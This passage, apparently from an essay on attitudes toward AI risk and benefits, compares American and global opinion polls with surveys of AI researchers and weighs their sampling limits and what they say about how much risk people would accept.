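| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |

Americans were about twice as likely to expect better medicine as a better economy, so the promise of cures seems to persuade them more than the promise of growth. Cures are also a stronger reason than growth for accepting risk in Jones's model, though survey respondents were judging how likely the benefits were, not how much risk they would justify. The gap between experts and the public doesn't show who is right. Experts know more about the technology, but they are also more likely to earn a good living from it.

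By autumn 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). That is a problem for politicians who say they are racing on the public's behalf. But people who want slower development might still oppose a slowdown if they expected China to take the lead.

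Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. This agreement is useful because the wording of a question can change people's answers. The article also reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That figure doesn't measure how much risk people would accept, since someone with a sick child might be very worried about extinction and still want a cure from AI as soon as possible.

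Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. That is well below Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent, but the survey is three years old and only about 15 percent of those invited replied.

Most of these surveys covered only Americans, while OpenAI and Anthropic name humanity as the beneficiary. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. This is some evidence against Barkett's claim that people in poorer countries tend to favour precaution over the companies' optimism. But Ipsos mostly surveys people online. In poorer countries, those people are usually richer, more urban and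 better educated than average, so the survey was less likely to have reached the people with the most to gain from cheap medicine.
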